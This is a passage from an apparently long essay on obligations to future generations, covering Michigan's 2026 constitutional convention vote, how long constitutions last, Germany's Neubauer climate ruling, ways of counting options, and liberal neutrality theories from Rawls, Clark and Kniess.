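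On 3 November 2026, Michigan voters rejected a proposal to call a constitutional convention. The state's constitution dates from 1963, and the youngest people who could vote on it then are now 84. The convention would have brought together 148 elected delegates in 2027, at a cost of about $10.2 million, and any revision would have gone back to the voters. WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026) reports 75.6 per cent against with 16 per cent of votes counted. The state board of canvassers certified the defeat later that month. Michigan Public's *Proposal 1 for constitutional convention fails in Michigan* (2026) describes approval as having grown since the first vote in 1978, but the yes share in the early count was well below the 33.4 per cent of 2010. Michigan will vote on the question again in 2042.

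An October poll described in CBS News' *Michigan voters oppose constitutional convention by nearly 2 to 1* found 51 per cent of likely voters against a convention and 26 per cent in favour. Support was higher among those aged 18 to 29, at 45 per cent, though that figure is rough because a single age group in a state poll is usually small. Jefferson would have expected this difference, since nobody under 34 had been old enough to vote on the question before.

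### How long constitutions last

Countries rarely give their constitutions an end date, so the evidence on how nations fare when a constitution ends comes almost entirely from unplanned endings. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers the constitutions of every independent state from 1789 to 2006. Of 792 constitutional systems, countries had replaced 518, formally suspended 82 and kept 192 in force. A change counts as a replacement only if its makers did not follow the old constitution's amendment procedure. The paper's survival model, which estimates the chance of lasting to each age and allows for constitutions still in force, implies that half are gone by age 18 and only 19 per cent reach 50.

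The life expectancy usually quoted for national constitutions is 19 years, from *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, the book that grew out of this research. Its conclusion calls Jefferson's number "uncannily prescient" because it matches this prediction. "Life expectancy" usually means an average, but the book's description at the University of Illinois's Cline Center states that only half of constitutions live more than nineteen years, which makes the figure a median. (The publisher's page has "nine years", probably a slip.) The figure is also a prediction from a model. An early draft, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2006), gave an observed mean of 14.9 years and an observed median of eight, and the 2007 paper gave a mean of 17. Those averages are low partly because a constitution adopted five years ago can have lasted only five years so far. If about a fifth of constitutions live past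 50, the true mean must be well above the median.

A worldwide figure also hides large regional differences. Jones (2025), in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, calculated an observed mean of 43 years for Western Europe, the United States and Canada, and about 15 for Latin America and the Caribbean.

The typical lifespan of a constitution matches Jefferson's 19 years only by coincidence. He calculated his figure from a table of deaths, while the data on constitutions record how long politicians, soldiers or crowds take to discard one. Frequent replacement does not necessarily mean that each generation governs itself. Elkins and colleagues count 29 constitutions in the Dominican Republic since 1844, mostly under authoritarian rule.

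One study of why some constitutions endure starts with a ruler who wants more power than the text allows. That ruler can give up, amend the constitution legally or discard it. Rulers are less likely to discard it if other people would resist, which the researchers expect when the drafting was inclusive. They are also less likely to do so if amendment is easy enough to offer an alternative. The results broadly agree. A constitution whose amendment procedure is one standard deviation easier than average has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, against 13 per cent for one that is one standard deviation harder. A court with power to review laws cuts the yearly risk of replacement by about 43 per cent, and a successful coup roughly doubles it. Approval by the public helps constitutions last in democracies but not in dictatorships. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, longer and more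 detailed texts last slightly longer.

These are correlations, and the model can only partly adjust for the possibility that stable countries, whose politicians already trust each other, choose easy amendment. Even so, making a constitution very hard to change seems to make people more likely to throw it out, which is a problem for founders who want their work to last.

### Madison's predictions

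Madison warned Jefferson that letting constitutions and laws expire regularly would lead to faction, insecure property and perhaps a period without a government, and that frequent revision would make people respect their government less.

The convention votes suggest that regularly asking voters whether to hold a convention can unite factions, which he did not foresee. Newsday's *Constitutional convention voted down* reports that unions, environmental groups, Planned Parenthood and officials of both major parties all opposed New York's convention in 2017. These groups disagreed on many other issues, but each had won something in the existing constitution and feared losing it. AP's *Alaska voters reject constitutional convention* reports that one opposition group in Alaska raised more than $4.5 million. Because the question united interests that already had protection, it caused little turmoil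 and little change.

Madison was right that expiring laws create insecurity, at least for taxes. In 2001 Congress passed a law that abolished the federal estate tax for people who died in 2010, but the law was due to expire at the end of that year, which would have brought back a top rate of 55 per cent. Families could not plan sensibly, because the tax on an estate might depend on whether its owner died before or after the end of 2010. Congress passed a two-year replacement two weeks before the deadline. It had chosen the original end date to satisfy a Senate budget rule, not to protect later people's freedom.

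The danger of an interregnum depends on whether a country uses expiry or review. Funding for much of the US federal government expires every year, and when Congress failed to agree on new funding in 2025, many agencies closed for 43 days. The shutdown left courts, elections and ordinary laws in place, but the expiry of a constitution would not. In the data of Elkins and colleagues, about one in seven of the 600 constitutional systems that ended were formally suspended, though none of this shows what a scheduled end would do. South Africa came close to a scheduled end in the 1990s but avoided an interregnum. Its interim constitution of 1993 gave an elected assembly two years to write a permanent one, provided for a referendum and then new elections if the assembly deadlocked, and stayed in force until its successor was ready. The same choice between expiry and review arises for proposals to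 make global commitments about AI temporary.

The evidence on respect for old constitutions is weaker. In *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), Elkins reports that a constitution's annual risk of replacement peaks at 27 in 1,000 at about age 15 and falls to about 20 in 1,000 by age 50. The decline fits Madison's idea, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that weak constitutions fail early and sturdy ones remain. The 2007 paper found peaks at about 10 and 35, so the pattern is uncertain. Elkins and colleagues also found that countries whose constitutions had lasted more than 17 years attracted about four times as much foreign investment, but they declined to infer that longevity was the cause.

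### Whether renewal is consent

Renewing a law is better evidence of consent than failing to repeal it, because renewal requires someone to act. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the people voting considered the law and could have refused to renew it. In 1982, Quebec's legislature attached the Charter's override clause to every law at once, which showed its opinion of the Charter but not of any particular law. Renewing thousands of expiring laws in bulk would show as little about consent to each one.

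A vote such as Michigan's has the opposite weakness, because voters consider one important question but their answer is ambiguous. A no may come from someone who approves of the constitution or from someone who dislikes it but fears what the delegates would do. Opponents of the convention argued, according to CBS News' *Michigan Proposal 1 asks whether voters want a state constitutional convention* (2026), that lobbyists might use it to reverse amendments that voters had already passed. The result therefore shows that most voters preferred the constitution to the only way of replacing it that they were offered. That is a modest kind of consent, but unlike Hume's sleeping passenger, a Michigander can object by marking a ballot, and if enough others agree, a convention follows. Oklahomans lack this option because their legislature has not put the question to them.

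Majority consent leaves out the people who voted the other way, and any interval between votes makes some people wait. A Michigander who turns 18 in 2027 will be 33 at her first scheduled vote on whether to call a constitutional convention.

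## Leaving options open as a duty to later generations

Some theorists hold that the living owe later generations open options, because the power to change laws helps later people only with choices that still exist. Michigan voters, for example, will get to decide whether to hold a constitutional convention, but no vote can bring back an extinct species. Open options are a range of worthwhile lives, policies and institutions that later people can still choose without undue hardship.

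The argument for leaving options open has two premises. Nobody alive knows what people in 2150 will value, and those people are entitled to decide for themselves how to live. Its conclusion is that the living should pass on the means to live in many ways rather than equip their successors for only one.

Our ignorance of what later generations will want and their entitlement to decide for themselves support different duties. If ignorance were the only reason to keep options open, the living would be hedging, like a host who cooks three dishes because she doesn't know her guests' tastes. Once she learns that they all want soup, she can make only soup. In the same way, the duty would shrink as forecasts improved, and it would vanish if the living could make their descendants want whatever was left. The entitlement to decide would still be a reason to keep options open even if forecasts were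 perfect, as Wall's example of the contented woman with no alternatives suggests.

The argument would also fail if the living knew nothing about their successors, because they could not tell a useful option from a useless one. But they do know that later people will need food, clean water and the ability to reason, and that most will probably want to know what earlier people tried. These things are useful in very different lives, so the living can pass them on without being strictly neutral between ways of life.

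### Barry, Brown Weiss, Feinberg and UNESCO

The political philosopher Brian Barry argued in *The Circumstances of Justice and Future Generations* (1978) that a generation that uses up the oil should not narrow the overall range of opportunities open to its successors. If it closes some, it must create others to make up for them, even at some sacrifice. Barry refused to judge whether a generation has met this duty by how satisfied later people are, since people can learn to be content with plastic trees. In a later essay on sustainability, he proposed that later people should be able to live good lives by their own conception of the good, and that the lives the present generation thinks good should be among those open to them.

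The international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss made conserving options the first of three principles in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989). It requires each generation to conserve the diversity of the natural and cultural resource base, so that it does not unduly restrict later generations in solving their problems and satisfying their own values. She wanted principles that would not require one generation to predict another's values. Unlike Barry, who considers what people can do with their inheritance, she considers how varied it is. If farmers replace a thousand local kinds of wheat with one that yields three times as much, their grandchildren may be able to do more, but they inherit less diversity, which could leave them without a resistant kind if a new disease strikes.

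In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg described rights that a child cannot yet exercise but that adults can violate in advance. He discussed *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. A boy who has learned only farming may be legally free to become an engineer at 21, but by then his parents have made that very unlikely. The argument extends naturally to later generations if rights rest on interests, because the interest view already covers people who are not yet born.

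Claudia Mills objected to Feinberg in 2003 that parents cannot keep every option open for a child, and that trying to do so has drawbacks. A girl who takes up ten instruments for six months each, for example, will not learn to play any of them. The objection applies to generations too. A language or craft remains a real option for later people only if some people now devote much of their lives to it, giving up other things to do so.

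UNESCO's member states applied this idea to institutions in the *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations* (1997). Article 2 calls for every effort to ensure that present and future generations have full freedom to choose their political, economic and social systems and can preserve their cultural and religious diversity. This freedom is subject to due regard for human rights, so it does not require preserving the option of slavery. The declaration is not legally binding. Some recent writers apply similar reasoning to AGI and propose plans for its arrival that keep options open.

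### The German climate order, step by step

The best-known legal use of the idea is a German court's climate order of March 2021, which lawyers often call *Neubauer* after Luisa Neubauer, one of the young people who brought the case. The dispute concerned the Federal Climate Change Act of 2019, which set emission limits for each sector to cut Germany's total by at least 55 per cent from its 1990 level by 2030. The Act left the limits for later years to a future government order.

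The complainants, some of whom lived in Bangladesh and Nepal, argued that the state was doing too little to protect them from climate change and that the law would force an "emergency stop" on them after 2030. The first argument failed. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), an official English summary, parliament has leeway in how it protects people, and a law aimed at climate neutrality (adding no more greenhouse gas to the air than is removed) was not manifestly unsuitable. The complainants won on the second argument, because they stood to lose freedom to future climate policy.

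The judges started from Article 20a of the Basic Law, which obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life with a view to future generations. They read it as a duty to reach climate neutrality and hold warming to the Paris Agreement limit of well below 2°C and preferably 1.5°C. Emitted carbon dioxide mostly stays in the air, so limiting warming means limiting the total the world may still emit. The German Advisory Council on the Environment had put Germany's share at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. The emissions the Act allowed through 2030 would have left less than one billion tonnes, at most about two years' emissions at the rate allowed for 2030.

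Almost everything Germans do still causes emissions, from heating a flat to driving to work. As the carbon budget runs out, the state will have to ban more of these activities, and judges will accept the bans because the constitution requires climate action. Each tonne that the law allows now therefore brings those bans closer. The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) called this an "advance interference-like effect" on freedom. Because the emissions are largely irreversible, it held that the state must justify this effect now, rather than when the bans arrive.

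In German law, an interference with a right must comply with the rest of the constitution and be proportionate. The judges found no breach of Article 20a, because estimates of the budget were too uncertain to serve as an exact limit. But they found that the Act breached proportionality, which they applied across time. One generation may not use up large parts of the budget with relatively mild effort if that would leave its successors with drastic cuts and comprehensive losses of freedom. The Act required the government to plan for the years after 2030 only once, in 2025, which might have left people too little time to adapt. The Court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to regulate the later years in more detail.

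The order required the state to begin the transition early enough for substitutes to exist when the prohibitions came, but it did not tell Germans to emit less before 2030. *Spielräume des Gesetzgebers bei der Ausgestaltung des Klimaschutzrechts* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), quotes the Court's example of transport. If parliament announces early that transport will be allowed only small amounts of emissions after a certain date, firms have a reason to develop other techniques, and people can choose jobs that need less travel. The state can then cut the sector's emissions budget without restricting freedom much. Barry's principle has the same structure, since it lets a generation use something up if it provides an adequate replacement.

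The Court avoided the question of whether unborn people have rights. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Future Rights of Present Generations* points out that the Court relied instead on the constitutional right to freedom of people already alive. A complainant who was 20 in 2021 will be 30 when the stricter limits begin. Because such complainants already exist, the non-identity problem is irrelevant, but nobody can bring such a complaint on behalf of people born in 2100. The *Maastricht Principles*, which a group of human rights experts adopted in 2023, go further and hold that human rights extend to future generations, because no human rights instrument limits them to the present.

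The Court's claim that later Germans will face prohibitions is less secure than it looks, because it holds only if they keep Article 20a, which the eternity clause does not cover. A two-thirds majority could repeal the article in 2035 and let everyone go on driving, but repeal would not restore the carbon budget. Later Germans would keep their cars in a hotter climate, so they would still have lost the chance to have both freedom and a tolerable climate. Germany also causes only about 2 per cent of the world's emissions, so its restraint protects this chance only if other countries act too. The judges replied that the state cannot evade its responsibility by pointing to other states' emissions, and must not give those states reasons to stop cooperating.

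Greipl and Hugo (2026) report in *Was ist vom "historischen" Klima-Beschluss geblieben?* that Parliament responded within months by raising the target for 2030 to 65 per cent, adding a target of 88 per cent for 2040 and moving climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. A later coalition removed the binding limits for individual sectors in 2024, and the Federal Environment Agency warns that Germany is likely to miss the 2045 goal under its present policies.

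The Court has since kept the doctrine narrow. Two people complained that the lack of a motorway speed limit would lead to harsher restrictions later. According to the Frankfurter Rundschau's *Kein Recht auf ein Tempolimit*, the judges refused to hear them because only total emissions, and not usually a single measure, can shift the burden to later people. Verfassungsblog's *Keine intertemporale Freiheitssicherung für den Sozialstaat* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Court also rejected a complaint from a student who was paying pension contributions without expecting equivalent benefits. One difference from emissions is that a later parliament can rewrite a pension formula. Public debt is an intermediate case, because a later parliament cannot easily escape a debt but can spread the repayments. Waldhoff, in *The Debt Brake as a Means of Intertemporally Safeguarding Freedom*, reads Germany's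 borrowing limits as protecting freedom over time.

### Counting options

A duty to leave options open requires some way to compare the options that two policies would leave. The simplest way is to count them. In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved that only a rule that counts options satisfies three conditions. First, any two sets containing a single option give equal freedom, because neither offers a choice. Second, two options give more freedom than either of them alone. Third, adding the same new option to two sets never changes which of them gives more freedom.

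The third condition has a consequence that is hard to believe. Suppose one traveller can go only by red car and another only by train. By the first condition, they have equal freedom. If both also get a blue car, the third condition implies that their freedom is still equal, so a red car and a blue car would offer as much choice as a train and a blue car. Measuring freedom by the number of options also makes the abolition of slavery a loss, because later people can no longer choose to own slaves, although nobody owes them that choice.

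The alternative is to weigh options by their worth. A rule that values a set of options only by its best member goes too far, because it implies that removing all the others loses nothing. A rule that adds up the worth of every option avoids this result, but only the living can decide what each is worth, so their values would determine which options survive. They can reduce this problem by allowing for the different values that later people might hold.

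### A valley, dammed or wild

Suppose a government can dam a valley or leave it wild. The dam would provide electricity, irrigation, drinking water, boating and a fishery. The wild valley offers hiking, rafting and grazing. Counting these options favours the dam by five to three. But people who inherit the wild valley can still build the dam, and if the dam's five options also count, the wild valley wins by eight to five. A botanist who separately counts the study of each of the wild valley's forty orchid species would get a much higher number. A rule that favours whichever choice leaves more options gives no reason to prefer one of these ways of counting over another.

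Suppose damming a wild valley would be worth 100 to each of two generations, and leaving it wild would be worth 80 to the first. The wild valley's value to the second generation is unknown, but it is equally likely to be 20 or 160, which averages 90. Damming the valley now yields 200 in total, while keeping it wild for both generations yields an expected 170, so the dam is better than permanent protection. But if the first generation leaves the valley wild and lets the second decide, the second will build the dam if the wild valley is worth 20 to them and keep it wild if it is worth 160. They get 100 or 160, an average of 130, which brings the expected total to 210. Compared with building the dam now, the first generation gives up 20 and the second can expect 30 more.

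In a 1974 paper on the development of wild land, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that anyone estimating the benefit of an irreversible decision should subtract something for the options it closes. In the dam example, keeping the options open has extra value only because no one knows what the wild valley will be worth to the second generation. If everyone knew it would be worth exactly 90, they would build the dam, because waiting would yield only 180.

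Waiting is not always best. If the higher of the two possible values were 130 instead of 160, the total from waiting would be 195, and the government should build now. The result also depends on how hard the dam is to undo. Between 2011 and 2014 the United States removed two dams from the Elwha River in Washington State, and salmon returned. If the second generation could fully restore the valley at a cost of 10, building now would yield 225 on average, more than waiting would. If the dam flooded the only place where an orchid species grew, no later spending could bring the species back.

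Leaving the valley wild can close options elsewhere. If the dam would have generated 400 gigawatt-hours a year and a coal plant does so instead, the plant emits roughly 400,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide each year and uses up some of the carbon budget at issue in *Neubauer*. Germany closed its last three nuclear reactors in April 2023, which spared later people some radioactive waste. AFP's *Beschwerde gegen Stopp von Atomenergie-Nutzung scheitert vor Verfassungsgericht* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Court rejected, mainly on formal grounds, a complaint by four people that the closure and other energy measures used up too much of the carbon budget. A duty never to close an option would forbid both keeping the reactors and shutting them down, since keeping them adds waste and shutting them down can add emissions.

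### What options cost, and who can use them

Some options cost little to keep. In 2008 Norway opened a seed vault in the Arctic that cost about nine million dollars to build and now holds duplicates of more than a million crop samples. Researchers withdrew some of the samples in 2015, after the war in Syria cut them off from their own collection near Aleppo. Other options are expensive. In the valley example, the first generation gives up 20, and if many of its members have no electricity, that sacrifice may matter more than the 30 that a richer second generation can expect to gain, even though it raises the two generations' combined total.

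Preserving something does not always keep it available. Clay tablets in Linear A, the script of Bronze Age Crete, have survived for more than three thousand years, but nobody can read them. Seeds are of little use to people who have forgotten how to grow the crop. People may also be unable to pay for what has been preserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a harmful resource policy risks leaving later people an inadequate range of options, unless they have technologies for adapting to it and can afford to use them. The options that matter are therefore those a person can know about and pay for, and schools and a tolerable distribution of wealth do as much as forests to keep them open.

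How much the living owe later generations depends on which standard applies. If a country has twenty wild valleys, damming one leaves people who love such places plenty of choice, but damming the last leaves them none. Raz requires an adequate range of options, which allows the early dams and forbids the last one if wild country is part of an adequate range. Barry's standard is stricter, since a generation must make up for any narrowing of the overall range, even if what remains would be enough.

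## Staying neutral about how future people will want to live

Anyone who decides what counts as an adequate range of options seems to need a view about which lives are worth living. Many liberals think governments should not rely on one. They argue that people reasonably disagree about what makes a life good, and that a state that belongs to all of them should not justify its policies by ranking their answers. Philosophers call this principle liberal neutrality. It looks especially attractive for people who do not exist yet, because nobody can ask them what they value. But it may leave the living free to destroy things that later people would have built their lives around.

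### What a neutral state has to avoid

Suppose a government builds a bridge to an island whose people have fished and spoken their own language for centuries. Thirty years later, most of the young people have moved to the mainland, and few of their children speak the language. If the government built the bridge so that islanders could reach a hospital, its justification was neutral between ways of life, although the bridge's effect was not. If it built the bridge because ministers thought fishing was a backward way to live, it violated neutrality of justification, and would have done so even if nobody had moved.

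Most defenders of neutrality, including Rawls, ask only that a state's aims and justifications be neutral. The political philosopher Johannes Kniess (2024), in *Shaping people's preferences*, calls neutrality of effect a "hopeless ideal", because a state has to set its laws one way or another, and any choice encourages some preferences over others. Hostility towards gay people has fallen in countries that legalised same-sex marriage, for example, partly because the law made such couples seem ordinary. Refusing to legalise it would also have influenced opinion.

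A neutral state also needs a way to tell whether it has treated its citizens fairly. Measuring how satisfied they are, or whether they have what the best life requires, would require it to rely on their aims or judge them. Rawls proposed comparing their shares of primary goods, which are things people can normally use whatever they want out of life, such as basic liberties, opportunities, income and the social conditions of self-respect. The philosopher Britta Clark illustrates the problem of choosing a measure in *Neutrality, nature, and intergenerational justice* (2020) with a state that measures justice in basketballs. Such a state would treat people with no interest in basketball as having a weaker claim to live as they choose. Income is a fairer measure because one citizen can spend it on basketballs and another on a pilgrimage.

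### Just savings

Rawls derived his principles of justice from an imaginary meeting, the original position, whose members choose rules for their society without knowing their own wealth, talents or aims. To extend the idea across time, he supposed that they also do not know which generation they belong to. But they know that they are contemporaries. Earlier generations have either already saved for them or not, so they lose nothing by agreeing to save nothing for later ones.

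In 1971 Rawls solved this by assuming that the members care about their descendants. The historian Katrina Forrester (2016) points out in *The problem of the future in postwar Anglo-American political philosophy* that this gave them a reason to provide for two or three generations but not for the remote future. Rawls later replaced the assumption with a requirement that they choose a principle they would want all previous generations to have followed. Someone who might have been born just after a spendthrift generation has good reason to reject a rule that permits saving nothing.

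According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls's just savings principle applies in two stages. While a society is still too poor to sustain just institutions, each generation must save so that its successors can establish them. Once those institutions are secure, justice requires only what is needed to maintain them, not endless growth, although Rawls also thought people should leave their descendants at least the equivalent of what they had received.

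The principle therefore protects courts, schools and an economy able to pay for them, and leaves later people to decide whether to farm, pray or climb mountains. The requirement to pass on an equivalent does little to change this, because a generation that cuts down a forest and leaves factories of the same value seems to have met the requirement, even though later people can no longer walk in the forest.

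### The Horrible World

Clark tests these theories with what she calls the Horrible World, a name she takes from Barry's remark about people who no longer miss real trees and birds. In this world, the rivers, beaches and wild species that many present ways of life depend on are gone. People can still meet all their biological needs through technology, and they live under just institutions with an adequate set of other options, some of which may exist only because earlier people destroyed nature. Anyone who finds this world unjust therefore has to explain why on grounds other than hunger, poverty or oppression.

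Neutral theories seem to offer no objection to the Horrible World. A river is not a primary good, since some people's plans go better if they can dam it. Dworkin treated the dispute between the builders of a useful dam and defenders of the snail darter, a small fish the dam would wipe out, as a conflict of preferences for citizens to settle democratically. Rawls allowed the state to pay for preserving nature, but only if citizens agreed unanimously or nearly so. The just savings principle does not help either, because the Horrible World has kept its just institutions.

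The political theorists Tim Hayward and Steve Vanderheiden have proposed that every person, present or future, is entitled to a share of "ecological space", roughly the productive land and water needed to supply what people consume and absorb their waste. Clark replies that a generation could stay within its share and still destroy every wild place. Replacing an ancient forest with a fast-growing plantation might even leave later generations more productive land.

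Rawls and Dworkin seem to have expected that free and fairly treated citizens would protect enough of nature on their own. Clark thinks this is too optimistic. In her example, a just society has a forest of 100 acres. One year its citizens vote, by a huge majority or even unanimously, to clear an acre for a basketball factory, and the next year they clear another for a museum. Eventually only 50 acres remain, though every vote was fair. The citizens are very unlikely to tear down the factory to replant the trees, but they can vote again on clearing any acre that remains. People who have only known 50 acres will also think that size is normal.

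Suppose, for example, that conservationists have a 95 per cent chance of winning each year's vote on a particular acre, and that the votes are independent. The acre then has only about an 8 per cent chance of surviving 50 votes.

Clark then argues that the reason for being neutral counts against permitting this. Liberals wanted a neutral measure of justice so that people could form, revise and pursue their own ideas of a good life. Most ways of life that die out can be revived. A person who wants to live as a samurai today will have little success, but she can still have a sword made and learn to use it. A person in the Horrible World who wants to watch wild birds is more like someone today who wants to live among dinosaurs. Other pursuits depend on one particular place, such as the canyons of Bears Ears in Utah, which members of the Zuni tribe regard as their ancestral homeland. If a theory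 of justice permits one generation to destroy such things, it lets that generation decide which lives its successors can lead, which neutrality was supposed to prevent. Clark can argue this without claiming that watching birds is better than playing basketball.

Her principle limits the living even when they all agree. They may unanimously stop funding space exploration and build a basketball court in every American county, because their successors can reverse the decision. But the principle forbids them to develop the last public lands, because nobody could restore the ways of life that depended on that land.

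### Impossible lives and unpopular ones

Clark's principle forbids less than her forest example suggests. If the way of life is watching birds in a wood, 50 acres are enough, and probably ten, so only the loss of the last usable acres would wrong anyone. But felling a particular grove is wrong from the start if the way of life is worship in that grove. What the principle forbids therefore depends on how narrowly one describes a way of life, and Clark leaves this open. She observes that a generation could hardly fail in a duty to keep "being outside" possible, while a duty to keep real snow at every ski resort would be unreasonable, and she suspects that the right description lies somewhere in between. But it is hard to choose one without judging which pursuits matter, which neutrality was meant to avoid.

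Possibility is also a low standard. A single reserve that admits a thousand visitors a year would keep birdwatching possible in a country of eighty million people, even though most of them would never do it.

The samurai example is also weaker than it looks. A samurai belonged to a hereditary class and usually served a lord, and one person cannot bring back either alone. Parts of a culture can disappear as completely as a species, since no one can learn an unrecorded language after its last speaker has died. Clark says her analysis could extend to works of art, temples and churches, and it would presumably cover languages as well. If so, the living would owe it to later people to preserve much more than nature, although recording a language costs far less than leaving a valley undeveloped.

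The principle also cannot be absolute, because some pursuits become impossible for later people once someone succeeds at them. A climber can devote a life to first ascents, and each one makes that mountain's first ascent impossible for everyone born later. Few people would say that Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay wronged later climbers on Everest. The living must therefore weigh the claim that a pursuit should remain possible against other claims, including their own. Clark still gives neutral liberals a reason they lacked to treat the loss of the last wild places as a matter of justice between generations, and not merely as one preference losing out to another.

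### Golding's moral community

In the early 1970s the American philosopher Martin Golding started from the same ignorance about what later people will value and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Hubin's *Justice and Future Generations* reports his view that people have obligations to future generations because, and to the extent that, those generations belong to their moral community. Membership depends on sharing a similar idea of a good life, which becomes less likely the further ahead one looks, so the obligations weaken. Golding suggested that if the living owe distant generations anything, it may be a duty not to plan for them.

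That suggestion is a sensible warning against designing a society for 2300. But Golding's view is awkward as a theory of obligation, because people who used their freedom to adopt new values would lose some of their claims on earlier generations. Their claims would be secure only if they chose as their ancestors would have wished. A generation could also reduce its duties by raising its children to be unlike itself. Hubin calls the view an odd and undesirable form of relativism, and Forrester reports Barry's objection that it recognises obligations only to people whose way of life we would accept.

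Donald Strole, in *Rights, Obligations and Future Generations*, limits a similar idea to certain duties. He imagines a government that launches a satellite designed to explode over Russia in 200 years. The people it kills will have a right to life whatever they believe, so the launch is wrong. But he thinks duties to provide goods that a particular society values, such as a lawyer for anyone accused of a crime, extend only to the next generation. This avoids the worst consequence of Golding's view, because nobody loses protection from harm by changing her values. However, it gives remote generations little ground to complain about the Horrible World, which lacks only birds and where nobody is poisoned or hungry.

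### De-Shalit's community across generations

The political theorist Avner de-Shalit (1995), in *Why posterity matters*, also bases duties on community, but his community extends over time. Its members inherit a culture, argue about it and expect others to carry it on, and he holds that their duties to those others are a matter of justice, not charity. His encyclopedia entry, *Future generations, obligations to* (1998), describes this communitarian approach as perhaps the most plausible. *The Community, the Nation, and Obligations to Future Generations* applies the approach to nations, arguing that severe climate change or resource depletion harms people alive now if they regard the nation as part of who they are.

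This view has an advantage over theories that rely on the claims of people who do not exist yet, because the people it says are harmed are already alive. It also explains the Zuni attachment to Bears Ears better than any list of all-purpose means could. But it protects only what some community cares about. If every member of a nation preferred factories to forests, none would suffer the harm it describes. A nation might also preserve its own woods and import timber from another country's. Colin von Negenborn (2024), in *Sentiments and Posterity*, complains that the literature has taken the moral force of these communities for granted, and warns that communitarianism may turn into undue particularism, an unjustified preference for one's own group.

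The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related duty that does not depend on sharing a community with later people. On this account, the living have a duty to their predecessors, and to contemporaries whose projects extend into the future, not to wilfully destroy highly valuable things they have inherited. Later people benefit but have no corresponding right. Those who made the Horrible World would have violated this duty, whatever its inhabitants came to want. The duty is not neutral, however, because someone has to judge which inherited things are highly valuable.

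### Promoting good lives openly

Perfectionists hold that the state may judge which lives are worthwhile and promote them. A perfectionist can say that people who never meet a wild animal have poorer lives, whether or not they notice. Liberal perfectionists such as Raz add that a good life has to be one the person has chosen, so the state should mostly offer good options and avoid forcing people into them.

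The danger is that a state can be confidently wrong. For more than a century, Canada's residential schools took some 150,000 Indigenous children from their families and tried to replace their languages and religions. Officials said this was for the children's benefit. Raz's own principles would condemn the coercion. But a perfectionist state could harm later generations without coercing anyone, for example by paying for opera houses and letting every other kind of music die out.

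As with the valley and the dam, some mistakes are easier to undo than others, since later people can drain a marsh they do not want but cannot bring back an extinct bird. A perfectionist who doubts her own judgement therefore has reason to preserve even some things she does not admire, so in practice her position is close to Clark's.

### Tobacco and people with no preferences yet

Neutral liberals often say that a government may help people get what they already want but may not tell them what to want. This rule is hard to apply to future people, because present policy influences which preferences they form. In 2023 the British government proposed permanently banning shops from selling tobacco to anyone born from 2009 onwards. Supporters of such measures often say that most smokers wish they could quit. People who have never smoked or have not been born have no such wish, and Kniess thinks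 it more honest to admit that the aim is to stop people from forming a preference for smoking.

Kniess argues that a neutral government may discourage smoking. If it does not intervene, tobacco companies still influence what its citizens want. They have advertised cigarettes to boys as daring and to girls as a sign of empowerment. Rawls himself wrote that an economic system creates wants as well as satisfying them. Since some influence is unavoidable, Kniess proposes that governments choose among influences by asking whether they protect "generic goods", such as health, liberty and wealth, which people have reason to value whatever their plans. Smoking kills more than eight million people a year, and discouraging it protects people's health without requiring the government to take a position on what makes life worthwhile. Governments acted similarly, he suggests, when they discouraged foot-binding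 and the use of arsenic on the skin, largely for the sake of people who would otherwise have grown up wanting these things.

He adds that it would be unfair to encourage later people to want more than a just distribution could give them, for example by raising children to expect a level of consumption the environment cannot sustain. In Meijers's Cheap Justice, parents commit the opposite wrong by teaching their children to be satisfied with very little.

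Liberty is a generic good as well, so a policy is not justified merely because it protects health. Kniess compares how a smoking ban based on date of birth would affect different groups. Current smokers have the strongest complaint, but this ban lets them keep buying cigarettes. Adult non-smokers lose an option that few would use, since a New Zealand study found initiation rates of 3.1 per cent among people aged 20 to 24 and below 1 per cent among those over 34. Future people gain health and money, and he expects only a small minority to miss smoking, perhaps as few as now regret that duelling is illegal.

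That expectation is a weak justification, because people in the Horrible World might not miss birds either. Kniess rejects the argument that people's later approval justifies a policy, since a state could defend forcing an official religion on its citizens in the same way. He also notes that future people will greatly outnumber today's smokers, but this settles little, because the same is true of anyone whom a long-lasting policy burdens.

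There are better reasons to distinguish the two cases. Smoking, unlike birdwatching, damages the health that people need for other pursuits. A tobacco ban also leaves the plant in existence, so if a later parliament repealed the ban, cigarettes could be available again within a year or two. In Clark's terms, the ban makes smoking impractical but not impossible.

### Whether generic goods are neutral

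Kniess's argument assumes that generic goods are useful in any reasonable life, but they might only be things that people in certain societies happen to value. He describes them as goods valued in pluralistic societies, and he concedes that their value changes with social norms, needs and technology. Reading was of little use to most Roman ploughmen, but a person who cannot read today is at a serious disadvantage almost everywhere. Money matters less to a monk who has taken a vow of poverty, although Rawls could reply that the monk is free to give it away. Health is more plausibly useful in any life, but people disagree about how much it matters. A boxer gives up some of it to win a title, and a devout person may give up some by fasting.

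A further problem arises only between generations. A government distributing goods among its present citizens can take the economy as given and ask what is useful within it, but each generation also passes on an economy. If it leaves its successors a society organised around markets, they will need money, and their need will seem to confirm that money is useful in any life. Generic goods may therefore be neutral between the lives people can lead in one kind of society but not between kinds of society. The problem is smaller for clean water and the ability to reason, whose usefulness depends less on institutions, so a generation that doubts its list of generic goods has most reason to protect these.

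### Whether liberal institutions are an imposition

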